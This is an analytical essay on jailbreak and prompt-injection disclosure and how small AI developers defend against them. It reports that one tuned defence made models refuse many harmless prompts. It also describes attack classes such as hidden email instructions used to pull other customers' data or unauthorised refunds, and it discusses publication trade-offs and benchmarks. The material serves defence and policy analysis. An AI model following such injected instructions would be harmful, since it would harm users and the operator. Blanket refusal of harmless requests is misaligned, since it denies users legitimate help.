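A team that can't afford to tune a defence might reuse one that works on a similar model. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this idea on 82 models from 24 providers. They needed only the models' answers, not their weights, so the method also works on hosted models. It has four steps:

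1. Send the same $m$ prompts to every model.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Call the average for model $i$ on prompt $j$ $\mu_{ij}$.
3. Calculate how far apart each pair of models is:

$$D_{ii'}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\mu_{ij}-\mu_{i'j}\rVert^2}.$$

4. Place the models on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible. (The researchers used eight dimensions.)

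A new model's neighbours on the map then help to predict its attack success rate. Helm and colleagues combined this prediction with the new model's own results on the same few prompts to find the most vulnerable quarter of models. They measured accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. The score was 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, compared with 2,622 prompts in the full test.

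With 50 prompts, though, counting the new model's failures worked about as well. The map helps mainly with ten prompts or fewer, and sending 50 costs a small builder almost nothing. The prediction is therefore more useful to a company that has to check dozens of models or configurations than to one with a single product.

Helm and colleagues ran one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 system prompts, and its attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Some of that spread may come from the judging, since one of their two judges only looks for refusal phrases, and a system prompt can change how a model words a refusal. Even so, builders should rerun their tests when they change the system prompt.

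To study the reuse of defences, they put one example of an attack and a refusal in front of every prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 such examples and kept the best. They then gave other models the example that had worked best on their nearest neighbour, and compared this with an example from a random model by the same provider:

| Source of the defence | Fall in ASR, refusal-phrase judge | Fall in ASR, GPT-4o mini as judge |
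|---|---|---|
| Nearest model on the map | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Random model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

The nearest neighbour was the better source by only 0.9 points under the judge that reads the whole response. Few models need their own tuned defence. On 15 target models, defences from three well-chosen models gave 93% of the benefit of choosing from all 23 (99% under the second judge). The transfer experiment took about 1.5 million model calls and cost around $1,000, so one organisation could do it and share the results.

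However, this defence also cut the share of harmless prompts that the models answered from 73% to 41%, or from 68% to 47% under the second judge. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much, so the example mostly made the models refuse more of everything. Even without the defence, the models answered only 73% of the harmless prompts, which suggests that some of them looked suspicious. Ordinary customer questions might be refused less often, but a support assistant with this defence could easily annoy more customers than it protects. Helm and colleagues didn't test other kinds of defence, so nobody knows yet whether guards or fine-tuning recipes transfer in the same way.

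### Products that read outside content

Prompt injection is often a bigger risk than jailbreaks for a product that reads emails, web pages or documents. Jailbreaking a shop's assistant usually just gives the attacker a bad answer, but instructions hidden on a web page can affect every user whose assistant reads the page. The damage can be serious if the assistant can send emails or make payments. Lakera lists prompt injection among the most common incidents in its survey, alongside data leaks and biased outputs.

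The four routes give less protection against prompt injection. A hidden instruction may call for an action that is harmless in itself, such as forwarding a message, so the model's safety training and a general filter are unlikely to block it. The two Meta guards that Fomin tested missed most prompt injections.

Builders can reduce the damage from an attack by limiting what the assistant can do. If it can read only the orders of the customer it is talking to, a hidden instruction can't make it reveal anyone else's. Builders can also require a person's approval before the assistant sends money or deletes anything, and remove tools it rarely needs.

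Two public test sets are available besides AgentDojo, which CAISI used. InjecAgent, an academic set from 2024, has about 1,000 cases in which a tool returns text with a planted instruction. Microsoft's BIPIA tests models that answer questions about emails, web pages, tables and code. All three contain fixed, public cases, so a builder should also plant instructions in the kinds of documents its own product reads.

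### The week after an attack is published

Suppose a company that sells boilers has a customer-service assistant, which two developers maintain alongside their other work. The assistant runs on a fine-tuned open-weight model on the company's own server, behind a hosted filter. It reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. It is a plausible target, since the security company Pillar found that customer-service and support assistants drew 25% of the attacks it studied, according to SC Media. On Monday, researchers publish a jailbreak for the base model, with 60 prompts and code that generates more. The results below are invented.

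**Monday (3 hours).** Nobody will patch the company's copy of the model, so the developers test it themselves. They put requests that are forbidden but harmless, such as a refund without a receipt, into the 60 prompts and run them on a copy of the assistant that has no customer data and can't make payments. With the filter on, 21 of the 60 prompts work (35%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 48%).

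**Tuesday (4 hours).** They move the refund rules from the system prompt into the payment code, which now requires a receipt number, plus staff approval for anything above £50. A jailbroken assistant can still promise a refund but can no longer pay one. They also set the filter to its strictest level and run 500 old customer messages through it, and it blocks 22, up from 4. At 1,000 messages a day, it would wrongly block about 44 customers, so they send blocked messages to a colleague, who spends about an hour and a half a day on them.

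Wednesday's work takes three hours. They hide the same technique in a test email that asks for another customer's address. The assistant tries to comply because its order search covers all customers, so they restrict the search to the sender's own orders.

On Thursday (6 hours), the team uses the published code to write 1,000 jailbreak variants with its own forbidden requests, adds 1,000 ordinary customer messages and reads 100 of each. Then it uses a consumer graphics card to train a small guard like the one Yang and colleagues built.

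**Friday (4 hours).** They test the guard on 60 variants from templates left out of training, and 3 still work. The interval for the success rate is roughly 2% to 14%, so they can't claim to have solved the problem, but the rate has clearly fallen. Over the weekend, the guard runs without blocking anything and flags 9 of 2,000 messages, all of them harmless.

On the following Monday, they let the guard send flagged messages to a colleague, which should mean four or five a day, and return the hosted filter to its normal setting. The week has taken about 20 hours of developer time. If they had stopped on Wednesday, after 10 hours, users could still have talked the assistant into saying foolish things, but it could no longer have issued an unauthorised refund or revealed another customer's address. They keep the 60 prompts and the test email and rerun them whenever they change the model, the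 system prompt or the filter.

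## Whether smaller developers gain most or fall furthest behind

On the Monday of the boiler company's week, two developers got 60 free jailbreak prompts and a free program for writing more from a paper. Anyone who wanted an undeserved refund could have read the paper that same morning, and the developers then spent 20 hours on defence. People who argue that small organisations gain most from publication focus mainly on the free material, while those who argue that they fall furthest behind focus on the 20 hours of work.

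### The case that they gain most

Finding an attack takes the same effort whether one organisation uses it or ten thousand do, and for the strongest models that effort is large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reports that his team of specialists needed over seven hours to break one model. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thinks a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's notes on a podcast interview.

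In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. A fairly small group therefore seems to hold most of the skill, and the boiler company is unlikely to employ anyone in that group.

Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to find an attack that works on 1,000 small products. If every developer looked for it separately, they would spend 40,000 hours in total. In practice almost none of them would look, so if the attack weren't published, they would probably never hear of it.

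A large developer may already have seen a published attack in its own traffic, so it learns less from the paper than a small developer does. On this view, publication gives defenders research they can't do themselves, and the smaller the defender, the more it benefits.

Withholding an attack doesn't necessarily keep it from attackers. Gleave's interview compares strong jailbreaks to zero-days, the undisclosed software flaws that people hoard and sell. If researchers stop publishing, attackers with money or good contacts can still get some attacks, but small defenders have neither the money nor the contacts.

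A firm that never fixes a model's weaknesses can still use published results to choose a better model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, makes this point in iAfrica, saying that firms hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

### The case that they fall furthest behind

Publishing a jailbreak saves both attackers and defenders the work of finding it, but defenders still have most of their work left to do. An attacker can paste the published prompt into a chat window minutes after reading it, while a defender has to notice the paper, reproduce the attack, change something and check that the product still works.

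Developers also have to do their own defensive work, because a defence tuned on one model often has to be tuned again for another, whereas a single paper helps every attacker who reads it.

Once the large developers have patched an attack, people who still want to use it will look for products that remain vulnerable. Gleave similarly expects that if all American developers adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models.

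Smaller developers often build on open-weight models, which researchers can optimise attacks against directly. Gleave says such attacks carry over to proprietary models less well than they used to, because companies' training methods have diverged. But Tan and colleagues found that they still carry over to private models fine-tuned from the same base. A published attack of this kind may therefore do much more harm to a small company's copy of a public model than to a frontier service.

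Time is also a problem. Gleave estimates that a safeguard takes about a year of iteration before a developer can rely on it in production, and he mentions hospitals that take more than a year to install ordinary software patches. He considers filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most promising defences for open-weight models, but this happens before a smaller developer receives the model. FAR.AI could test it on a near-copy of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano for about $100,000 per training run, and on a 120-billion-parameter model for around $2 million. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for a few hundred dollars has no say in whether the original training data is filtered.

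### A model of the trade-off

The two sides mostly agree on these facts and disagree about their size. A simple model shows which sizes matter.

Suppose that one attack works on a developer's product and the developer doesn't know about it. While the attack stays private, a few people use it, making $a$ attempts a month, all of which succeed. If someone publishes it, the number rises to $b$ a month. The developer takes $w$ months to fix the weakness, and after that a share $r$ of attempts still works. Over $T$ months, publication reduces the number of successful attempts if

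$$b\,w+b\,r\,(T-w)<a\,T.$$

The left side adds the successes before the fix to those after it, and the right side is what happens if nobody publishes. Solving for the delay gives

$$w<T\cdot\frac{a/b-r}{1-r}.$$

If $a=10$, $b=100$, $T=24$ and $r=0.02$, the developer has to fix the weakness within about two months for publication to help. These values are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured $a$ or $b$ for a real product.

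| Time to fix | Successes before the fix | Successes after it | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 25 | 48 | 73 |
| One month | 100 | 46 | 146 |
| Two months | 200 | 44 | 244 |
| Six months | 600 | 36 | 636 |
| Never | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| *Attack not published* | | | *240* |

Publication can hurt a developer much more than it can help one. A developer that fixes the weakness in a week avoids about 167 successful attacks, while one that never fixes it suffers 2,160 extra. It therefore takes about 13 developers that fix it in a week to offset one that never does. If all products attract equal numbers of attackers, publication reduces total successful attacks only if fewer than about 7% of developers never fix the weakness.

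That result depends heavily on how much publication increases the number of attempts. If attempts only double, from 10 to 20 a month, the gain and the loss are almost equal (about 226 against 240). In that case, publication still helps overall even if nearly half of developers never act.

If the repaired product still lets through a tenth of attempts ($r=0.1$), publication never helps. That is 10 of 100 attempts a month, the same number that got through before publication, so even an instant repair only breaks even. For publication to help, $r$ has to be below $a/b$.

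The measured values of $r$ lie on both sides of this limit. In the Rapid Response experiments, updating a guard cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks like those used in the update and by 93.6% for altered versions. Taking the remaining 0.4% and 6.4% as $r$ gives the developer 2.3 months and about four weeks. The shorter time is probably more realistic, because attackers can alter a prompt when it stops working. In Tan and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models, existing defences left at least 47% of the attacks working on average. With an $r$ that high, publication helps only if it no more than roughly doubles the number of attempts.

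**Attacks that already circulate.** If attackers already use the attack as much as they would after publication, then $a=b$ and the limit becomes $w<T$, so even a slow developer benefits if it has a fix within the two years. More likely, an attack starts out private and leaks. If it spreads among attackers after 12 months without the developer noticing, staying silent leads to 1,320 successful attempts instead of 240, and the limit on $w$ rises from two months to about 13. Whether a small developer gains from publication therefore depends a lot on how long the attack would have stayed private.

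The model leaves out any benefit a fix has against other attacks. Suppose the fix also blocks five successful attempts a month that use related techniques. Publication then helps even at $r=0.1$, provided the developer fixes the weakness within a little over five weeks. The size of this benefit is uncertain. Sangfor's updates to its guard mostly protected against the technique they targeted and did little against the next one.

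The model also assigns the same harm to every successful attempt, which is reasonable for unauthorised refunds but makes the model useless for jailbreaks involving weapons. It leaves out the drawbacks of the fix, including staff time and any harmless customers the new filter blocks.

### How this compares with Shevlane and Dafoe

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, is cited in the case against publishing for its warning against borrowing conclusions from software security. It compares what publication adds for attackers and defenders. Attackers gain more if they would not have had the knowledge anyway and if they can understand and apply it. The same is true of defenders, but their gain also depends on having the resources to look for a solution, finding one that works, and having a cheap way to spread it.

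Their factors correspond closely to the quantities in the model. The gap between $a$ and $b$ depends on whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway and how many can apply it. The availability of a working solution is $r$. The defender's resources and the cost of spreading a solution largely determine $w$.

For an ordinary software flaw, $r$ and $w$ are both usually small. A provider's patch to a hosted model is fairly similar, although $r$ is larger. Both are large for a company running its own fine-tuned copy.

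The model adds two points to Shevlane and Dafoe's account. One factor can't always offset another, because no speed of repair makes up for an $r$ above $a/b$. The effect of publishing an attack also depends on the defender, whereas they are mainly concerned with the overall effect on society. A publication can reduce total harm and still leave the slowest developers worse off.

For a decade, Gleave mostly thought that defending models against adversaries was hopeless. He now believes that defence has the advantage "with the right technologies" when someone wants detailed help with a harmful task over many messages. The attacker has to make the model understand the harmful goal and keep cooperating for thousands of words, without any monitor noticing. But the technologies he prefers, such as a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning, are controlled by whoever runs the service. He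 is much less optimistic about open-weight models. His team has broken each leading one within hours of starting work on it.

### Open-weight models and closed ones

Public comparisons of models hardly touch $a$ and $b$, but they do contain some evidence about who has fixed what.

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its researchers write the benchmarks and test new releases on them, using attacks from the company's public contests, and keep the test items private. According to a Gray Swan press release (2026), the company pays for these evaluations itself and keeps control of the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI labs and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia.

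Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on prompt injection, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives an attack success rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also open-weight. The best closed models were below 3%.

Closed models also differ a lot in how well they resist attacks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July 2026 results from what seems to be an earlier version of the same benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol. An application builder could therefore change its risk tenfold by switching from one closed service to another, without writing any code.

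In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found something quite different for jailbreaks. They tested 121 models through a platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and left the providers' content filters on. The jailbreak score combines three published methods, all from 2023: manipulative instructions and role-play, encoded text, and repeated rewriting of the prompt by a second model. Scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better. "Harmless prompts" measures how well a model avoids refusing such prompts.

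| Model | Weights | Published jailbreaks | Harmless prompts | Plain safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 99.5 | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| Claude-4.5 | Closed | 98.5 | 82.3 | 97.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 91.9 | 72.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 90.2 | 87.9 | 95.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | Open | 73.6 | 85.3 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Closed | 70.3 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Open | 47.8 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
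| Grok 3 | Closed | 47.4 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

Open and closed models scored in almost the same range on the jailbreaks. Even the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which a small company could run on one ordinary graphics card, scored 98.6.

Qwen3.5 resisted nearly every disguised request, as one would expect if publication had worked. The attacks had been public for more than two years, Alibaba may well have trained the model against them, and anyone who downloads it gets that protection for free. But Qwen3.5 did worse on undisguised requests, with the lowest score in the table, so it may have learned what old jailbreaks look like. This is only a suspicion, because the two scores use different requests and judges. A small developer could check it by putting its own forbidden requests into newer attacks.

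The two sets of results probably differ because the attacks were different. The tracker used private items from recent contests, which tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, while Deniz and colleagues used old, famous jailbreak methods. They also found that jailbreak resistance was the least consistent of the nine qualities they measured. The gap between a model's best and worst category of attack averaged 47 points, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

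They also found that a smaller developer can lose robustness without noticing. Training a small model to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 is a common way to make it more capable, but one such model's score for handling slightly altered text fell from 56.9 to 2.6 afterward. The test uses misleading changes of wording, such as distracting phrases in a sentiment-analysis task, and doesn't measure jailbreaks. Still, the drop is a reason to rerun safety tests after any change to a model's training.

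### What happened to known jailbreaks

CAISI tested published attacks more directly in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that hijacked their task.

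TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the models' weights on their own machines and used public jailbreak prompts. They can't have run GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 this way, because those models' weights aren't available, so the test probably compared DeepSeek models without added filters to hosted services that may have had them. The results without filters are still the relevant ones for a company that hosts DeepSeek itself.

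The American group also included the open-weight gpt-oss. TechRepublic reports a range of 5–12% for the American models, and gpt-oss-120B did well in the Qatar results. So open weights don't by themselves make a model easy to jailbreak with public prompts, as long as the attacker doesn't alter the model. The release has a political purpose (it quotes the Commerce Secretary on the dangers of relying on foreign AI), but the gap is too wide for politics to explain.

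DeepSeek doesn't seem to have acted on this kind of evidence. *Security Stress Test*, a later FAR.AI evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a jailbreak shared publicly for an earlier version, V3.2, still worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. Their three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

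Other large companies also leave published attacks unfixed. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four companies in FAR.AI's comparison were vulnerable to techniques that others already defend against. Gleave describes reporting universal jailbreaks to one developer that replied, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another gave the same kind of finding its highest priority. In the model's terms, $w$ depends on whether the developer cares as well as on its resources, and an indifferent provider's customers have to wait until it fixes the attack.

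CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. It describes the model's safeguards and security as "mixed", a milder verdict than CAISI gave DeepSeek. Because the two models come from different developers, the difference doesn't show whether CAISI's first evaluation prompted anyone to improve.

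### Investment or capability

Davies argues in a talk that deliberate effort by companies, rather than greater capability, has made some models harder to jailbreak. He measures robustness by how long his team takes to break a model. Judging by his examples, he gave the talk soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

He first compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to jailbreak with a public attack the team already knew, and the second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. In a contest his team ran with Gray Swan, models that did better on a test of advanced science questions were only slightly more robust. That increase in robustness is much too small to explain a fortyfold difference.

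He also compares the same model across subjects. One model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The model is equally capable in both cases, so this is probably his best evidence. It isn't conclusive, since some subjects may be easier to protect. Gleave thinks biology has a clearer boundary between harmless and harmful questions than chemistry does.

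Other measurements fit his argument. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that robustness didn't depend on model size. Deniz and colleagues found that overall scores rose steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Qwen3.5 gained 14 points between its 0.8-billion and 4-billion versions, but only 3 more by 27 billion.

The argument has weaknesses, some of which Davies admits. Hours of work by one team is a rough measure, particularly as the team improves with practice. He doesn't name the models or say what their developers spent, so he is inferring "investment" from what he saw of their work. His team had still broken every model it tested, and he expects attackers to keep improving.

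If Davies is right, smaller developers can't wait for a more capable base model to solve the problem, because it will protect them only in the subjects its developer cared about. A frontier company may work for months on preventing help with biological weapons and never consider whether a shop's AI assistant hands out discounts. But the argument also implies that a targeted effort can work at small scale, as the boiler company's did when it moved its refund rules into ordinary code.

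Davies's 10-minute example also bears on publication. A frontier developer had released a model that was still vulnerable to a public attack his team knew. Six months later, breaking another model took seven hours. He doesn't say whether the public attack helped anyone build the stronger defence, and the case for publishing depends on that link.

### What the comparisons leave open

Nearly every developer named above is large. Nvidia, Alibaba and Google are among the biggest companies in the world, and even Moonshot and Z.ai train frontier-scale models. "Open-weight" is therefore a poor stand-in for "small". Smaller developers often build on open-weight models, but their own prompts, filters, fine-tuning and tools can make the finished product easier or harder to jailbreak. The tests of finished products and fine-tuned copies described earlier, by Unit 42 and by Tan and colleagues, are more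 relevant to smaller developers, but neither study followed an organisation over time to see whether it fixed anything.

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of publication either. Qwen3.5 may resist the 2023 attacks because they were public, because Alibaba's own testers found similar ones, or because Alibaba trained the model to be suspicious in general. DeepSeek's models might have been just as weak if nobody had published any attacks. Separating these explanations would require testing with similar unpublished attacks, which rarely appear in public test sets.

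Nobody seems to have counted jailbreak attempts before and after a publication, either. Whether attempts rise twofold or tenfold changes the model's result more than almost anything else, and for now that figure is a guess.

### A study that would settle more of it

Researchers who find new jailbreaks usually decide when to publish them, but a study could randomise the date. The organisers would collect attacks that their discoverers already intended to publish, then release a random half immediately and the rest six months later. They would also recruit perhaps 60 small organisations, some that build on hosted models and some that run their own, along with a few large providers for comparison.

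They would measure the four quantities directly:

- The organisations' logs would show how often people try each attack before and after its release, which gives $a$ and $b$. A few decoy assistants, set up to look like ordinary customer-service products, would help to catch attempts on products that attract little traffic.
- Replaying every attack each day on a copy of each product would show when it stops working, which gives $w$.
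- Replaying altered versions after the fix would give $r$.
- Running a set of unrelated attacks at the start and the end would show whether a fix protects against anything else.

The held-back attacks serve as a comparison. If small products become more resistant to them at the same rate as to the published ones, publication isn't what improved their defences. If attempts using the held-back attacks rise anyway, withholding an attack doesn't keep it secret for long, and the case for publishing is stronger.

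The number of attacks matters more than the number of products, because some attacks become famous and most don't. If the number of attempts typically varies by a factor of about 4.5 in either direction from one attack to another, about eight attacks in each half would probably be enough to detect a tenfold rise after publication, while detecting a twofold rise would take about 75 in each half. Collecting 150 unpublished attacks would be hard but plausible, since Gray Swan's contests have produced thousands of attacks.

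The organisers should leave out anything that helps with weapons, use attacks that break a product's own rules, and warn the model providers in advance. A warning lets providers fix both halves early, so for builders on hosted models it would shrink the difference the study is meant to measure. It would affect companies running their own copies much less. Taking part might also make a small firm more careful than usual, so at least some participants should supply logs and a test copy but receive no results until the end.

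A cheaper version could use existing data. A company that hosts a filter for thousands of products has dated logs of what people sent to them. It could pick 50 jailbreaks with known publication dates and count matching attempts in the weeks before and after publication, separately for its small and large customers. This wouldn't show how quickly anyone repairs a product, and it would miss firms that have no filter. But it could replace the guess about $b/a$ with a measurement, probably within a few weeks.

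## Choosing what to publish and who gets it

Researchers who find a jailbreak decide when to publish it, how much detail to release, and who can see it.

Five releases cover most of the range from open to closed. Mazeika and colleagues put HarmBench's prompts and code online for anyone to download. Li and colleagues share their dataset of multi-turn human jailbreaks with people who apply for it. FAR.AI published a redacted report on its comparison of commercial models and gives the full version to a short list of organisations. 0DIN sells early access to its reports. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers support, runs a private exchange for its members. The table shows what each offers a smaller developer.

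| Release | Can it test with the attacks? | Can it train on them? | Does it get them in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: open prompts and code | Yes | Yes, after checking the licences | On the same day as attackers |
| Multi-turn human jailbreaks: prompts on application | Only for research | Not for a commercial product | After approval |
| FAR.AI: redacted report | Only after rebuilding them | Only after rebuilding them | After the large developers |
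| 0DIN: paid feed | If it pays | If the contract allows it | Customers see reports hundreds of days before others |
| Frontier Model Forum: members only | No | No | Only through the members' own fixes |

### From open to closed

Anyone can download an open release anonymously, but the files go out of date because nobody has to maintain them. MLCommons (2026) keeps its jailbreak prompts private but lists reproducible attack code among its priorities, so that others can check and regenerate its test items. If MLCommons released that code, small developers could run fairly recent attacks on their own models.

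Li and colleagues took more precautions with their 2,912 prompts, which come from 537 conversations. They removed the full set of model answers and any jailbreak that might contain sensitive information, checked the rest against US export controls with lawyers, and showed the data to the developers whose defences they had broken. Applicants get the prompts under a licence for non-commercial research, so a university lab can train on them, but the boiler company probably can't even use them to test its refund assistant. A criminal could still get them by lying on the application form. Li and colleagues also published a compendium of tactics from dozens of commercial red-teaming projects, which a small team can use to write its own multi-turn tests.

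Timm and colleagues offer FAR.AI's unredacted report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, who apply by stating their name, organisation and intended use. A company that fine-tunes a small model belongs to none of these groups. It would probably benefit most from the software that combines the jailbreak techniques. The software can test thousands of prompts, and the researchers say it could produce millions for developing safeguards. The public report explains how the software works, but the company would have to build its own version.

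0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page shows 92 reports and hides 767, so outsiders can see roughly 11% of them. 0DIN promises customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the reports that model providers use to patch their systems. A typical public entry describes the class of attack in a sentence, such as impersonating an authority figure while reframing the task, and gives no prompt. Such an entry can remind a developer to test for that class, but it can't serve as test data. 0DIN profits from the delay, since customers would have less reason to subscribe if it published every report after a month. Developers who build on a hosted model may benefit without paying once the provider has patched it, but companies that run their own copy don't.

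The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the most closed of the five. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats such as likely attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared "jailbreak repositories" through a system that protects their intellectual property and complies with competition law.

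The Forum's director named the six members in testimony to a US House subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). A smaller developer might well fine-tune an open-weight model from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, but these companies aren't members, so they don't receive the members' data and can't use it to fix their base models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also discusses sharing with governments and with fields such as cybersecurity. Neither plan includes small developers.

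### Who the limits keep out

The boiler company can download HarmBench freely. To get the other four releases, it would need a research purpose, professional standing, money or membership. The people who set these conditions want to exclude attackers, but a small, honest company is about as likely as a criminal to fail them.

Criminals who are refused access to jailbreaks may lose less than other applicants, because they may have other sources. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises work by Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across social platforms. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on Telegram, while posts on X advertise the other sites. The evidence about quantity is thin because the article gives no counts. Aliapoulios also calls part of his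 account of X subjective, and it's unclear whether people sell jailbreaks on Telegram or the data they steal with them.

FAR.AI's comparison is better evidence because combinations of mostly public techniques broke two of the four flagship models. Some attackers are also learning the techniques. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

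Known techniques circulate freely, but a new attack may not. The techniques that broke Grok 4.5 produced no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who finds one for those models has probably found something that isn't on the forums, and publishing it could help attackers a lot. The argument that an attack is "already out there" is therefore much stronger for a new combination of old tricks than for an attack on the best-defended systems.

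Li and colleagues used a version of this argument when they released their dataset. They judged the added risk low because many other collections of handwritten jailbreaks were already widely available. That seems reasonable for 2024. But in their experiments, the conversations in the dataset defeated defences that had stopped most automated attacks, which is some reason to think the dataset gave attackers more than the existing material did.

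### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

An author who has to judge how dangerous an attack is could use a standard rating. In November 2026, the Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework and invited comments until December 21. The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes as follows:

| Score | Category | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
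|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model performs cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | Without a redesign, it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
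| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find.

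The scores also depend on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives an example in an earlier draft scale, which it developed with partners and published in July 2026. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have scored high in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. It would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

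The framework covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 during the comment period. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to help organisations find the most serious jailbreaks and decide what to fix first, so it isn't a guide to publication.

Scoring an attack could still inform a decision about whether to publish it, because publication changes the score. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The Forum's discovery score is similar, with a 3 meaning that anyone can look the technique up.

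An author can therefore score an attack twice, first assuming it stays secret and then assuming it is published. Suppose an attack scores 1 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 2 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery. Publishing a description raises the discovery score to 3 and the total from 5 to 8 out of 12, if the scores are simply added. Publishing a working program might also raise the deployment score to 3, for a total of 9. If the capability gain is 0, the ceiling keeps the rating low either way, so the rating gives no reason to withhold the attack. If the capability gain is 3, the attack is serious even as a secret, and the author should contact the developers at once and hold back the prompts.

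According to published accounts, the four scores cover severity and likelihood. They don't cover which defenders are vulnerable, whether those defenders can fix the problem, or whether they could get the data another way. It can therefore be right to publish one jailbreak and withhold another with the same rating. If a jailbreak affects a single hosted model, the developer can patch it for everyone, and publishing the prompts helps few other defenders. If it affects an open-weight model that thousands of companies have copied, publishing may be the only way to reach them.

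0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* does measure how widely an attack works:

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,B_V+0.15\,B_M+0.30\,R+0.30\,F).$$

Here $B_V$ is the share of vendors affected, $B_M$ the share of models affected, $R$ the share of subjects on which the attack works, and $F$ the average fidelity of the answers. An attack scores 6.95 if it affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and has 80% fidelity.

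This scoring method is more useful to someone who has written a transferable attack, but it counts each model once, no matter how many products run on it. An attack with perfect marks for subjects and fidelity that works on one vendor out of five and one model out of ten scores 6.65, even if that model is the one most small companies have copied.

A small developer may also care most about jailbreaks that the Forum's framework ranks lowest. Talking the boiler company's assistant into an unauthorised refund gives nobody a new way to attack computers, so it would score 0 for capability gain. The Forum stresses that 0 doesn't mean harmless and leaves these cases to ordinary policies and security ratings. A low rating can be a good reason for an author to publish openly, since attackers gain little and the large developers are unlikely to hurry to fix the problem. But the author has to check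 separately whether the same technique unlocks help with chemical or biological weapons, which the framework doesn't cover.

### Telling developers first

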